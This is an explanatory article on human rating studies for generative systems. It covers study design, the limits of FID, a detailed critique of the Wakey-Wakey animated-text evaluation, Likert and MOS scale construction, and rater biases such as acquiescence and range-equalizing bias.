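# Human rating studies of generative systems that have no quantitative metric

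## What a human rating study is and when researchers turn to one

In a human rating study, people answer set questions to judge the outputs of a generative system, which is a program that makes pictures, animations, melodies or text. Researchers use these studies because no formula gives a trustworthy score for much of what such systems make. They show a new system's outputs to a group of raters, usually beside those of an older or simpler system, called the baseline. Raters may say how strongly they agree that an animated word is pleasing, or pick the sadder of two melodies. The researchers then average the answers or count the choices, and report which system did better. Some researchers now use AI models in place of human raters.

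Han, Tanveer and colleagues (2026) ran a typical human rating study in *Strike a Chord! Modal Kinetic Typography*. Their system turns a letter into a small moving picture, such as a V that beats like a pair of wings. They gave 44 people ten cases to judge. A case is one input that every system receives, here a letter with a typeface and a caption. For each case, the raters ranked three clips: one from the new system, one from an earlier research system and one from the commercial model Astra (GPT-6). First place earned two points, second place one and third place none. When raters ranked the clips by how well they moved, the new system averaged 1.32 points, against 0.89 for the earlier system and 0.79 for Astra.

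### The name, and some neighbouring kinds of study

Most papers in computer graphics and computer vision call this a "user study". Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, object to the term. It originally meant testing a real system on its prospective users, such as a word processor on people who might want to write documents. A crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) who clicks on the nicer of two pictures isn't using a system. The term also covers so many designs that readers cannot tell from it what the researchers did. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend "human rating study" for the common survey about outputs.

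In an interface test, by contrast, people use the tool while researchers count clicks, time the task or watch where someone gets stuck. One project can need both kinds of study. *Wakey-Wakey* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that makes a word move like the character in a GIF. Its rating study was a questionnaire in which 33 people rated finished animations. In a separate interface test, 20 people made their own animations with the tool and rated how practical and intuitive it was.

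Researchers who work on text generation also distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which concerns properties of the output, from extrinsic evaluation, which concerns whether the system does the job it was built for. Rating studies are intrinsic, so high fluency ratings for a weather report don't show that it helped anyone prepare for the weather. Extrinsic evaluation is rare. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found it in three of 89 conference papers from 2018.

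Data labelling looks much like a rating study to the rater, but researchers use the answers to train or check a model rather than to judge a system. A real-or-fake test also differs from a rating study, because every question has a right answer. In *HYPE* (2019), crowdworkers saw images one at a time, half of them real and half generated, and said which was which. A generator's score was either people's error rate with unlimited time or the shortest viewing time they needed to classify images accurately. Such a test suits portraits of imaginary people but not an animated word, which nobody would mistake for a photograph.

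Rating studies can overlap with real-or-fake tests and data labelling. For *RAISE* (2025), people rated the realness of individual images, some real and some generated, from 0 to 100, and their 14,100 ratings became a dataset.

### Three meanings of "no metric exists"

Xie and colleagues give two different reasons for using a questionnaire. There is no "ground truth", and their field is young and lacks standard metrics. Researchers who say they have no quantitative metric often have a third reason.

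Sometimes there is no correct answer to compare a system's output with. Neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting, is a clear example. A computer can estimate how much of the photograph survives and how closely the brushwork resembles the painting. But Ioannou and Maddock (2024), in *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer*, report no agreement on how to balance the two. More data would not settle how much of the photograph to give up for a closer match to the painting's style.

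Other tasks have too many correct answers to list. A program that describes a table of figures in words can do so well in countless ways, but the usual automatic scores compare its text with one or a few reference texts written by people. As van der Lee and colleagues point out, a correct but unexpected wording can then get a low score. The machine-translation studies they cite found that adding more reference texts brought the scores little closer to human judgement.

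Sometimes a task has no metric only because it is new, and that can change quickly. A year after *Wakey-Wakey*, *Dynamic Typography* (2024) reported two automatic scores for the related task of animating a letter from a written prompt, one for likeness to the original letter and one for the match between clip and prompt. Of the four systems compared, Gen-2, a general text-to-video model, matched the prompts best and preserved the letters worst. By 2026 Han and colleagues could list scores for jerkiness, tearing, stillness and more, but they still ran a rating study. They warned that a clip that hardly moves does well on several of these scores and that a drawing with no letter in it can score best on concept.

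According to *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024), every image captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 used human evaluation. The share began to fall in 2015, a year after the release of a large public set of captioned images, probably because automatic scores had improved.

### A score for the set and none for the picture

Image generation seems to contradict all this, since it has had a standard metric for years. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, works on two collections of images, one real and one generated. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. For each collection one computes the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together. The distance between the real collection $r$ and the generated collection $g$ is

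$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

and lower is better. Nothing in the formula refers to any single image. *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) notes that scores of this kind describe whole populations, often of about 100,000 images.

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so differences that leave these unchanged do not affect the score. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature mean and covariance approached those of a large photograph collection. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs from the same source. That test was contrived, but FID can also mislead in ordinary use. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes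 a common setting that makes each image follow its prompt more closely. Turning it up improves individual images but worsens the FID. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) observes that the best generators already get better FIDs than real photographs, although their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones.

A field can have a reasonable metric for a set of generated images as a whole and still have none for the property its researchers care about, such as whether a given picture is beautiful or looks like the work of a given painter.

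### From rarity to routine

Human evaluation used to be rare in computer graphics research. Bylinskii and colleagues found it in 3 of the 103 papers at the 2008 meeting of SIGGRAPH, the field's main conference. That year, researchers in human-computer interaction showed that Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could supply raters. Within a few years, graphics and vision researchers were hiring them by the hundred.

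The practice is now close to standard in neighbouring fields. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) found human participants in 74.1% of the papers at the main visualization conference in 2024 and 2025. Human evaluation was less common in text-to-image research. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) found it in 20 of 37 papers, while the other 17 used only automatic scores.

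Even as rating studies became common, researchers often reported them incompletely. Of those 20 papers, four disclosed how many ratings each image received and none reported how well the raters agreed. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) notes that even the well-known paper behind Stable Diffusion omits the number of evaluators and the number of comparisons each one made.

### The argument behind the averages

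Suppose a team has written a program that composes short melodies, and wants to show that it writes sadder music than an older program. The team asks each program for ten sad melodies, plays all twenty to thirty raters, and asks after each one how sad it sounds, from 1 to 7. The new program averages 5.1 and the old one 4.3. To get from these averages to "the new program is better at sadness", the team needs four premises:

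1. The answers reflect the property the team meant to ask about.
2. The systems differ only in what the team is testing.
3. The raters paid attention and resemble the intended audience.
4. The difference would hold for new raters and new cases.

If one of them fails, the averages are still correct as averages, but the conclusion no longer follows.

The property a question is meant to measure, here sadness, is called the construct, and validity is how well a measurement captures it. Validity would be low if, for example, the raters were judging how slow the melodies were. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated. A rater who gives the same melody a 6 on Monday and a 2 on Friday is not reliable. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because thirty raters could agree perfectly while all judging tempo instead of sadness.

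Researchers often use agreement between raters as a sign of reliability. Otani and colleagues tried two wordings on the same 200 pictures and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.18 for a general question about quality and 0.39 for a question about whether the picture looked AI-generated or real. They count this as an improvement, and for their purposes it was, but the second question is also narrower. Part of the gain in reliability may have come from measuring something other than general quality.

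Suppose the new program plays its melodies on a recorded cello and the old one on an electronic tone. The cello is a confound, meaning a difference between the conditions that isn't under study but could explain the result. Otani and colleagues mention a less obvious confound in some published text-to-image comparisons, which showed the models' pictures at different resolutions. Bylinskii and colleagues also warn that if the baseline is always on the left, raters may work out which picture is the new one and favour it.

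The melody study uses a within-subject design, in which every rater hears both programs, so it rules out the possibility that one program scored higher because its raters were more generous. Suppose Ana gives the new program 6 and the old one 5, while Ben, who is less generous, gives them 3 and 2. Both put the new program one point ahead. If Ana had heard only the new program and Ben only the old one, the new program would have won by four points. With the roles swapped, the old program would have won by two. Comparing each rater's two scores cancels out these differences in generosity. The design doesn't rule out the cello as an explanation, and it makes the order of listening matter, so researchers shuffle the order for each rater.

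Researchers try to check that raters are paying attention by including trials with an obvious right answer, but who the raters are is a separate concern. For *Prism* (2026), a system that generates video with sound, 200 adults recruited on a university campus compared clips based on videos from YouTube and BiliBili. About three quarters were students and the rest were faculty. People on a campus probably judge which clip looks sharper much as the wider public would, but it is harder to say whether they share the public's tastes.

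Ten melodies are very few for drawing conclusions about new cases. Otani and colleagues found that rankings of text-to-image models became stable only with more than 500 pictures per model, but many papers use fewer than 100. The choice of cases also matters. Half of the ten letters that Han and colleagues showed their 44 raters were representative examples of the baseline's work, and the other half came from a pool in which both research systems had captured the concept well. This selection favors the baseline, and the result applies less surely to arbitrary letters and captions than to letters like these.

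Even if all four premises hold, the study shows only how an output compares with the baseline. As Otani and colleagues remark, an output can win because it is good or because the baseline is weak.

### Whether to run a study at all

Bylinskii and colleagues conclude that running no study is better than running a perfunctory one. Papers in their field are hard to publish without a table showing higher numbers for the new method, and reviewers seldom examine whether numbers from human raters mean anything, so a hasty study passes for evidence. Bylinskii and colleagues also object to reviewers who cannot tell whether the images are better and ask for a study instead of deciding. As a warning, they describe a paper about a software library submitted to a 2022 machine-learning conference. Two reviewers marked it down heavily, in part because it had no user study. The library already had thousands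 of users, but anonymous review had hidden that fact from the reviewers. The conference accepted the paper and rebuked them.

Researchers who skip a rating study still have to show something, so they show examples they picked themselves. Ioannou and Maddock found side-by-side pictures with the authors' own commentary throughout the style-transfer literature, and without raters or a good metric, researchers have little else to show. Even twenty inattentive raters have the advantage that they did not build the system. Reiter (2021), who works on text generation, thinks that in many settings even a weak human evaluation means more than an automatic score. But he also describes a machine-translation study in which some automatic scores tracked the careful judgements of professional translators better than crowdworkers' ratings did, so using human raters does not guarantee a reliable evaluation.

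The reply is right about hand-picking, but a perfunctory study does not fix it, because if raters see only hand-picked examples, their scores will reflect that selection. Publishing the outputs for a random sample of cases is less work and more honest, and readers will see for themselves if one system is plainly better. If the difference is slight, or lies in how sad a melody sounds to other people, readers need a careful study as well, and Reiter says a good one takes several weeks of work.

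## One study from start to finish: rating animated text

*Wakey-Wakey* (2023) presents a tool that animates text by copying the motion of a GIF. The paper reports two questionnaires that tested whether the lettering copied the motion convincingly and whether it kept the GIF's emotion. The same 33 people answered both. The studies were careful but left gaps, as is typical of this method.

### The tool and its baseline

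The tool takes a GIF and a word, and tracks ten points on the moving character in the GIF from frame to frame. In a digital typeface, control points define the outline of each letter. The tool moves every control point along with the tracked points, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. This alone would distort the letters badly, so a further step pulls neighbouring control points back towards their original arrangement. One setting balances keeping the letters' shape against following the motion. The letters buckle if it is too low and hardly move if it is too high. The researchers chose its default value by experiment.

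Their baseline was the First Order Motion Model (FOMM), a general program that makes a picture copy the motion in a video. The new tool uses FOMM's tracking but moves clean outlines, whereas FOMM repaints the word as pixels and sometimes breaks a stroke or adds stray marks. FOMM was a fairly easy baseline to beat because, as the researchers already knew, it struggles when the objects in the video and the picture are as different as a cartoon dog and a word.

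### What the raters saw

The researchers advertised on social media for raters from a local university and paid each £3.50. Most were between 18 and 24, and all used emojis often. Everyone completed Study I, on motion and looks, before Study II, on emotion.

Each question in Study I showed a GIF and a word animated to copy its motion. Raters said how strongly they agreed that the text was "aesthetically pleasing" and that the text and the GIF "move similarly", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (6). The researchers picked 20 GIFs at random and showed each one twice, once with the new tool's output and once with FOMM's. This made 40 questions with two ratings each, and every average was calculated from 660 ratings.

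Most of the design choices kept some unwanted influence out of the ratings:

- **Pseudo-words.** The text came from Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. A real word such as "party" would have brought a mood of its own.
- **Random order.** Raters get bored, and they also get used to the task. Shuffling the questions stops either effect from falling mainly on one system.
- **One typeface.** Every word was in a typeface called Akronim, so neither system could win by having prettier letters.
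- **A rating of the still font.** Raters judged the lettering before they saw it move. This let the researchers ask whether animation had improved it or spoiled it.
- **No repeated GIFs.** The researchers give this as a guard against confounds, presumably meaning that no two cases shared a GIF. Within Study I every GIF did come up twice, so a rater could recognise it and compare the two systems from memory.

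Akronim was also a convenient choice because it has over 300 control points, and the tool works best with typefaces that have many. The researchers could therefore make all the clips without correcting any by hand. The GIFs, from a set of 77 about a character called Puppy Maltese, also suited the tool, which works best on a simple moving figure against a clean background. The ratings therefore measure the tool's performance in favourable conditions.

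### Study I: motion and looks

The new tool won clearly on both questions. The table gives mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | New tool | FOMM | Still font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 4.71 (1.21) | 2.34 (1.60) | 3.79 |
| Similarity of motion | 4.85 (1.06) | 3.31 (1.59) | not applicable |

On this scale, 3 is neutral, 4 is "somewhat agree" and 5 is "agree", so raters mildly liked the new tool's clips and mildly disliked FOMM's. The researchers report that both differences were significant at the 0.001 level.

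The still font's score is the most useful number in the table. The new tool's clips scored 2.37 points higher than FOMM's on aesthetics, but only 0.92 points higher than the still font. The other 1.45 points, more than half of the gap, come from FOMM making the lettering uglier than the still font.

Even the 0.92 should be read with some caution, because raters scored the still font before they had seen any damaged letters. In the main part of the study, half of the clips were FOMM's, and a clean word may look better beside them. Shuffling a still word in among the clips would have made the comparison fairer.

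The similarity ratings may also depend on how intact the letters are. A letter's movement is hard to follow when its strokes keep breaking, and a rater who dislikes a clip may rate it lower on every criterion.

### Study II: emotion

For Study II, the researchers used the emotion labels in the GIF set to choose two GIFs for each of six basic emotions: sadness, happiness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Raters saw the 12 resulting animated words and reported emotion on the Affective Slider, a pair of on-screen sliders that each ran from 1 to 100. One recorded valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, and the other recorded arousal, or how activated it is.

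When the researchers plotted the average ratings, each emotion's text was close to its source GIFs, and happiness and sadness were far apart. The text was closer to neutral, around 50, than the GIFs were, so some of the emotion had been lost. Anger and disgust were hard to tell apart. Answers varied more on arousal than on valence, perhaps because people find arousal harder to judge.

Similar ratings for a GIF and its animated text are weaker evidence that the text conveys the GIF's emotion than they seem. If a GIF scores 70 for valence and its text scores 58, the scores are fairly close, but a word that conveyed nothing might score 50, which is not much further away. Happy and sad text received different ratings, which is stronger evidence, but the researchers call that difference significant without reporting a test. They also left FOMM out of Study II, so the study doesn't show whether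 the new tool conveys emotion better than the baseline does.

The same lead researcher measured emotion differently in another project that year, *Creating Emordle* (Xie, Shu and colleagues, 2023). The team animated whole word clouds and asked raters whether each animation conveyed happiness, sadness, anger, fear, "others" or "none". The words were again filler, this time in plain Arial. Dancing words conveyed happiness to 47.1% of raters, fading words conveyed sadness to 47.1%, and shivering words conveyed fear to 40.4%. Words bursting outwards were meant to convey anger, but 25.5% of raters chose happiness and only 21.6% chose anger. A list of named emotions shows that kind of misreading more directly than a pair of sliders does.

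In a pilot, *Emordle* also asked people to rate the strength of an emotion on an absolute scale. The answers varied so much that it switched to showing two clips side by side and asking how much stronger the emotion was in one of them. It also included quality checks, and excluded 30 of 100 raters in one study and 18 of 150 in the other. *Wakey-Wakey* mentions no such checks and accepted every response. Its fastest rater finished Study I in 3.5 minutes, or about five seconds per question, and each question asked for two ratings.

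### What the researchers conceded, and what they left unclear

The researchers acknowledge that emotion came through less strongly in the text than in the GIFs, and that they did not separate the effect of the motion from that of the typeface. Large movements can also distort letters, they say, especially in typefaces with few control points. A word has no limbs or face, so some movements are hard to transfer to it. The researchers say that a "goodbye" may crawl like a snake but can hardly swing its neck like a giraffe, and that the tool may copy a wave of the hand but miss the blink of an eye.

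They leave other matters unclear:

- **Where the GIFs' own emotion ratings came from.** The plot includes ratings for the source GIFs, but each of the 12 questions in Study II showed one animated word. The researchers don't say who rated the GIFs, or when. If the same people rated a GIF just before its text, the memory of it could have pulled the two scores together.
- **Whose emotion the raters reported.** The instruction on the screen was to rate "your emotion toward the displayed GIF", which asks for felt emotion. The researchers describe the answers as perceived emotion, meaning what the clip seems to express. These can differ, since a furious cartoon puppy may well make people laugh.
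- **Whether the tool had already seen the test GIFs.** The researchers gave its motion tracker extra training on the Puppy Maltese set and then drew their test cases from that set. They don't mention holding any GIFs back, or whether the baseline had the same training.
- **What the significance test counted.** Its independent observations could have been the 33 raters, the 20 GIFs or the 660 individual ratings.

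The extra training is the most worrying of these for Study I. If the new tool was the only one that received it, part of its lead could come from training on the test material.

### How later researchers judged animated lettering

The *Wakey-Wakey* questionnaire had no question about legibility, which later researchers treated as one of the main requirements of the task. *Differentiable Variable Fonts* (2025) lists the tool among methods that, it argues, either neglect legibility and consistent style or cannot guarantee them. The results of Study I cannot rule out this problem, because a word can be pleasing and move like a puppy without being readable.

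*MG-Gen* (2025) presents a system that turns a still design into a motion graphic. Ten people rated each video on a five-point scale for statements such as "The text elements include sufficient animation while remaining readable". This statement combines animation and legibility, so someone who finds the text lively but illegible has no good answer.

To evaluate the 2024 system *Dynamic Typography*, which animates a letter from a written prompt, raters picked the best of four clips. They were told to consider whether the letter stayed legible, the clip matched the prompt, and the movement was coherent. The new system won 44.76% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *Dynamic Typography* reports 62 responses and eight questions, and the percentage fits 222 votes out of 496, so 62 people probably answered eight questions each. The system won clearly, but the votes don't show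 which criterion was responsible, because one rater may have chosen the most legible letter and another the clip that best matched the prompt.

Levy, Margolin and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparison for a neighbouring task, animating vector drawings. In *LiveSVG*, they asked crowdworkers which of two clips they preferred overall. In their headline result, on an established set of test drawings, the new system won 182 of 210 comparisons (86.7%) when it used the best of three video models for each drawing. With a single video model throughout, it won between 51.0% and 66.7%. Levy and colleagues defend the selection as realistic because a user can preview the videos and choose one, but the 86.7% therefore measures the system together with a person choosing its best output.

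In their September 2026 ranking study, Han and colleagues asked about motion and visuals separately. The new system came first on both, with 1.28 points on visuals. The earlier research system, *Dynamic Typography*, came second on motion, ahead of Astra, but Astra came second on visuals, with 0.90 points to *Dynamic Typography*'s 0.82. A single vote for the best clip would not have shown that the two systems switched places.

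In Han and colleagues' second study, 39 people ranked clips of letters that could move but not change their basic shape. The new system averaged 1.48 points, compared with 1.17 for an earlier clip-art animator called AniClipart and 0.34 for Astra.

Rankings cancel out differences in raters' generosity, but they don't measure absolute quality. Each ranking is worth three points in total, so the average across the three systems is always one point, whether the clips are all superb or all dreadful. Despite its faults, Study I could show that FOMM's clips looked worse than a motionless word.

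The instructions in this 2026 study may also have biased the result. Han and colleagues told raters that shape and motion should arise from the letter's own structure "rather than being pasted on". They took this criterion from the earlier definition of the task and argue that it applies equally to *Dynamic Typography*, which also bends the given outline. But Astra tends to redraw the subject, so the instructions put it at a disadvantage.

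### Still no agreed metric

As of late 2026, researchers have many automatic scores for animated lettering but have not agreed on one that could replace raters. The closest to a common measure is X-CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a clip matches a caption. Levy and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and the *Dynamic Typography* team all used it.

Motion has little effect on X-CLIP scores. In Levy and colleagues' comparison, the motionless drawings scored 0.211, while the animation systems scored from 0.206 to 0.216. When Han and colleagues shuffled the frames of their clips, the score changed by less than 2%. They therefore use X-CLIP only to measure whether the right subject appears, and rely on the raters to judge motion.

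Han and colleagues devised most of the other scores in their paper, and some of these don't match the raters' judgments. When letters could change shape, the parts of Astra's drawings moved most relative to one another and their outlines stretched least, but Astra came last in the human ratings of motion. Han and colleagues point out that much of Astra's drawing never moves and that the rest often glides at constant speed, which looks unrealistic. The automatic test in *AnimationBench* (2026), which covers character animation, has a similar weakness because it estimates a clip's appeal partly from how much it moves.

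Automatic scores have done better where there is a right answer to copy. In *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), AI models watched a video of an animated web page and wrote code to reproduce it. The researchers compared eight automatic scores with people's preferences in 400 pairwise comparisons and found rank correlations between 0.667 and 0.737, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A GIF also provides something to copy, but a word has no legs or tail to match against a dog's, whereas a web page can reproduce its video exactly. A score for similarity of motion would need a definition of what counts as the same movement in a different body, and would then have to pass the same kind of check against human raters.

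## How a Likert question is built and what its numbers mean

The *Wakey-Wakey* raters answered a Likert item when they said how strongly they agreed that some text was "aesthetically pleasing". A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a single statement with an ordered set of answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of such items about one construct, and researchers add up or average each rater's answers to get one score. The two Likert items in *Wakey-Wakey* do not form a Likert scale because one was about looks and the other about motion, so their sum would not have measured either.

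A rating scale is any ordered set of answers, such as 0 to 10 for how sad a melody sounds. Every Likert item uses a rating scale, but many rating scales don't measure agreement with a statement. One example is the mean opinion score (MOS), used in speech and video research. In the usual version, a rater hears or sees one sample and picks a category from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"), and the researchers average the answers. The International Telecommunication Union standardised the method for judging telephone lines. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* that many standard speech measures were designed for recorded or transmitted voices, and that researchers now apply them to synthetic voices.

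People mix up the names of these scales. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes its mean opinion scores (MOS) as coming from a "5-point Likert scale", though its raters were not asked whether they agreed with a statement. MOS scales also differ in range and step size. *UniVocal* (2026) uses 1 to 3 in steps of 0.25, while *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (2024) uses 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5, so a score of 2.9 is nearly perfect on the first scale and middling on the second. The starting number changes the score too. *Wakey-Wakey* numbered its answers from 0 to 6 and reported 4.71 for aesthetics, but the same answers numbered from 1 to 7 would have given 5.71.

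### One true Likert scale in 37

*The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences on text generation. It found 48 papers with rating scales and 37 with Likert scales. Only one of those 37 combined its items into a single score, while the rest analysed each item separately. In 64 papers, the name of the scale was missing or imprecise. 68 papers treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers, which affects the choice of significance test, but only three gave a reason for doing so.

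Amidei and colleagues explain that someone who answers a block of items with identical labels probably uses the labels the same way throughout, which is the usual argument for adding that person's answers together. This argument doesn't apply to averaging one item across raters, because two people may disagree about how far "agree" is from "strongly agree". The items in a true scale are also meant to cover a construct together, and a single item may miss most of it.

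### How many answers to offer

Five-point scales were the most common in the papers that Amidei and colleagues reviewed. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven points for most tasks, because in older experiments seven gave the best reliability and validity, and adding more points did not improve reliability. But the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* reports that using more than five points did not improve agree/disagree questions. The two findings are compatible, since people may well be able to distinguish seven degrees of pleasingness but not seven degrees of agreement.

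A coarse scale can hide small differences. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) tested codecs, which are programs that compress sound, mainly with the ordinary five-point test and with MUSHRA. In MUSHRA, listeners rate several versions of a sound from 0 to 100, beside a clean reference and a deliberately poor sample called the anchor. With four codecs of middling to high quality, both tests separated most pairs, but only MUSHRA separated the third from the fourth. With four very good codecs, the five-point test did not separate those next to each other in the ranking. These results can't be attributed to the finer scale alone, because the MUSHRA listeners also had a reference and an anchor for comparison.

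Whether to include a neutral midpoint is harder to decide. Leaving it out forces raters with no leaning to pick a side, but including it can group together answers that mean different things. *UniSS* (2025), a paper on speech translation, asked raters whether two voices were the same and labelled the middle answer "Not be sure". A rater who heard a moderate likeness and a rater who couldn't decide would both have picked 3. It is better to label the midpoint as a real middle value and offer "can't judge" separately.

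People repeat extreme ratings more consistently than middling ones, according to studies cited in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In another study it cites, on recommendation systems, 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Removing the midpoint would not make middling ratings more consistent, because an undecided rater would then waver between the two answers on either side of it.

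When only the ends of a scale are labeled, each rater must decide what a 5 out of 7 means. Labeling every point helps raters interpret the scale more similarly, but the gaps in meaning between labels may be uneven, and translation can change them. Lechler and Balić cite evidence that "bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of quality than the labels between them, so ratings of very good systems cluster at the top of the scale.

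Long labels cause a different problem, because they can combine qualities that don't always occur together. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, a 2 means that the voice is heavily robotic and that pronunciation or intonation problems make it uncomfortable to hear, while a 3 means noticeable awkwardness but no major trouble understanding. A heavily robotic voice with perfect pronunciation fits neither. Short labels that differ in only one respect, such as "slightly pleasing" and "very pleasing", avoid this. I know of no reason to leave the middle points unlabeled when the labels are this simple.

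### Agreeing with a statement or answering a question

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Suppose this bias adds half a point to every answer, raising a new system's average from 4.5 to 5.0 and its baseline's from 3.0 to 3.5. The gap between them is unchanged, so the two systems can still be compared. But the baseline now scores above a neutral 3 only because of the bias, so its score doesn't show that raters liked it.

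A tendency to agree can't explain why FOMM's clips scored below neutral for aesthetics in *Wakey-Wakey*, since it would have raised the score. The still font's score just above neutral is less reliable, because raters with no strong opinion might have agreed out of politeness.

The lift can distort comparisons between systems. Raters cannot answer above the top of the scale, so the lift pushes the best systems' scores closer together. It may also be larger for outputs that raters are unsure about, and one system may produce more of those than another.

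One remedy is to pair a statement with its opposite. On a scale from 0 to 6, let $t$ be a rater's true opinion and $a$ the lift from agreement bias. The rater answers $t + a$ to "this is pleasing" and $(6 - t) + a$ to "this is displeasing". Researchers reverse the second answer by subtracting it from 6, then average the two:

$$\frac{(t + a) + \left(6 - (6 - t + a)\right)}{2} = \frac{(t + a) + (t - a)}{2} = t.$$

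The bias cancels if it is equally strong for both statements and neither answer reaches the end of the scale. However, raters must answer a second question, which they may misread if they are in a hurry.

The other remedy is to ask directly, "How pleasing is this?", with answers from "very displeasing" to "very pleasing". In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) noted that more than five decades of research had documented agreement bias, but few studies had tested the direct alternative. They compared the two formats and found that agree/disagree questions gave lower-quality answers. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a postal survey with 1,002 replies, about half on an agreement scale and half on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely". The results also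 broadly favoured the second format. The SOM Institute (2023), a Swedish survey organisation, cites an eye-tracking study in which direct questions took more intense mental processing, which may mean the answers were more considered.

*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), however, argues that there is little evidence that rewriting agree/disagree items as direct questions improves the data. The University of Wisconsin Survey Center calls the evidence for direct questions "more mixed than one might expect". Agreement bias is also hard to measure. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reanalysed an experiment on conspiracy beliefs and, after correcting a coding error, found that people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most prone to agree. A repeat on the same platform gave nearly the same odd result. The paper presents this as a warning about low-quality online samples.

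Most of this evidence comes from attitude surveys, and rating a three-second clip is a different task. Still, a direct question is shorter and names the property explicitly, so using one in a rating study has no downside.

### Why 4.7 in one study is not 4.7 in another

Small changes in a question's wording can change scores a lot. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) collected 15,360 ratings from 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half native speakers of Japanese. The samples were English sentences spoken by Americans and by Japanese learners. The researchers cleaned up every recording, then made three more versions by passing it through programs that rebuild speech. Different listeners rated how natural the speech sounded, how human-like it sounded, how natural it sounded as native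 speech, or how natural it sounded as non-native speech.

The table shows the mean ratings, out of 5, for the cleaned-up recordings of Japanese speakers.

| Question | English listeners | Japanese listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| Human-like | 2.89 | 3.65 |
| Natural as native speech | 2.51 | 2.78 |
| Natural as non-native speech | 2.91 | 3.10 |

All of these voices belonged to real people, yet their scores ranged from 2.51 to 3.65 depending on the question and the listeners. The ranking of the four versions varied much less. The cleaned-up recordings and a program called BigVGAN generally scored highest, and an older program, WORLD, generally scored lowest. But some wordings narrowed the gaps between versions. When Japanese listeners judged the Japanese speakers' English as native speech, all four versions scored between 2.68 and 2.78.

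Scores also depend on what else the raters see or hear. Raters tend to spread their answers over the whole scale, whether the samples in front of them are mostly good or mostly bad. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias. If raters did it completely, a sample of quality $q$ would get the score

$$s = 1 + 4 \cdot \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

on a five-point scale, where $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the worst and best qualities in the study. A system of quality 80 would score 4.4 among rivals ranging from 20 to 90, and 2.0 among rivals ranging from 75 to 95.

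Raters partly adjust their scores to the range of quality they hear. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took an earlier test of 187 speech sources, mostly synthesisers but with some human recordings, and ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the original test, nobody gave a sample from the top 11 the lowest score, but many listeners did when those 11 were tested alone. The source that came last among the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. High scores were still more common than low ones, so listeners kept some sense of absolute quality.

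Part of that 1.28-point drop may have occurred because the system's original score was high by chance. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top 11 systems by their original scores, and they suspect that this system's original rank was unreliable. But scores also fell in a second experiment, *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), in which listeners rated three speech systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. Cooper and Yamagishi report that the older systems lost a full point but kept their order.

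The effect may help explain why the speech system Tacotron 2 had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, but 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that the studies differed in listeners, sentences and much else. The later studies probably also compared it with better systems.

A narrow range of quality has the advantage of making raters attend to small differences. In the original test, 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 sources differed significantly, compared with 25 when those 11 were tested alone. But the same stretching of scores can make a trivial difference look large.

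Some raters instead avoid the ends of the scale. *ODAQ* (2024), a collection of audio ratings, calls this contraction bias. Its lowest average rating for any item was 10.6 out of 100, although some listeners gave zeros.

Showing every rater the same good and bad examples makes scores more stable, but they can still shift. When Lechler and Balić replaced a poor anchor with a better one, the codecs' scores fell. In the version of the test that presents one system at a time, two codecs of similar quality also switched ranks, which Lechler and Balić could not fully explain. Scores usually shift or spread out without changing the order of the systems, but the order can change, especially when systems are nearly equal.

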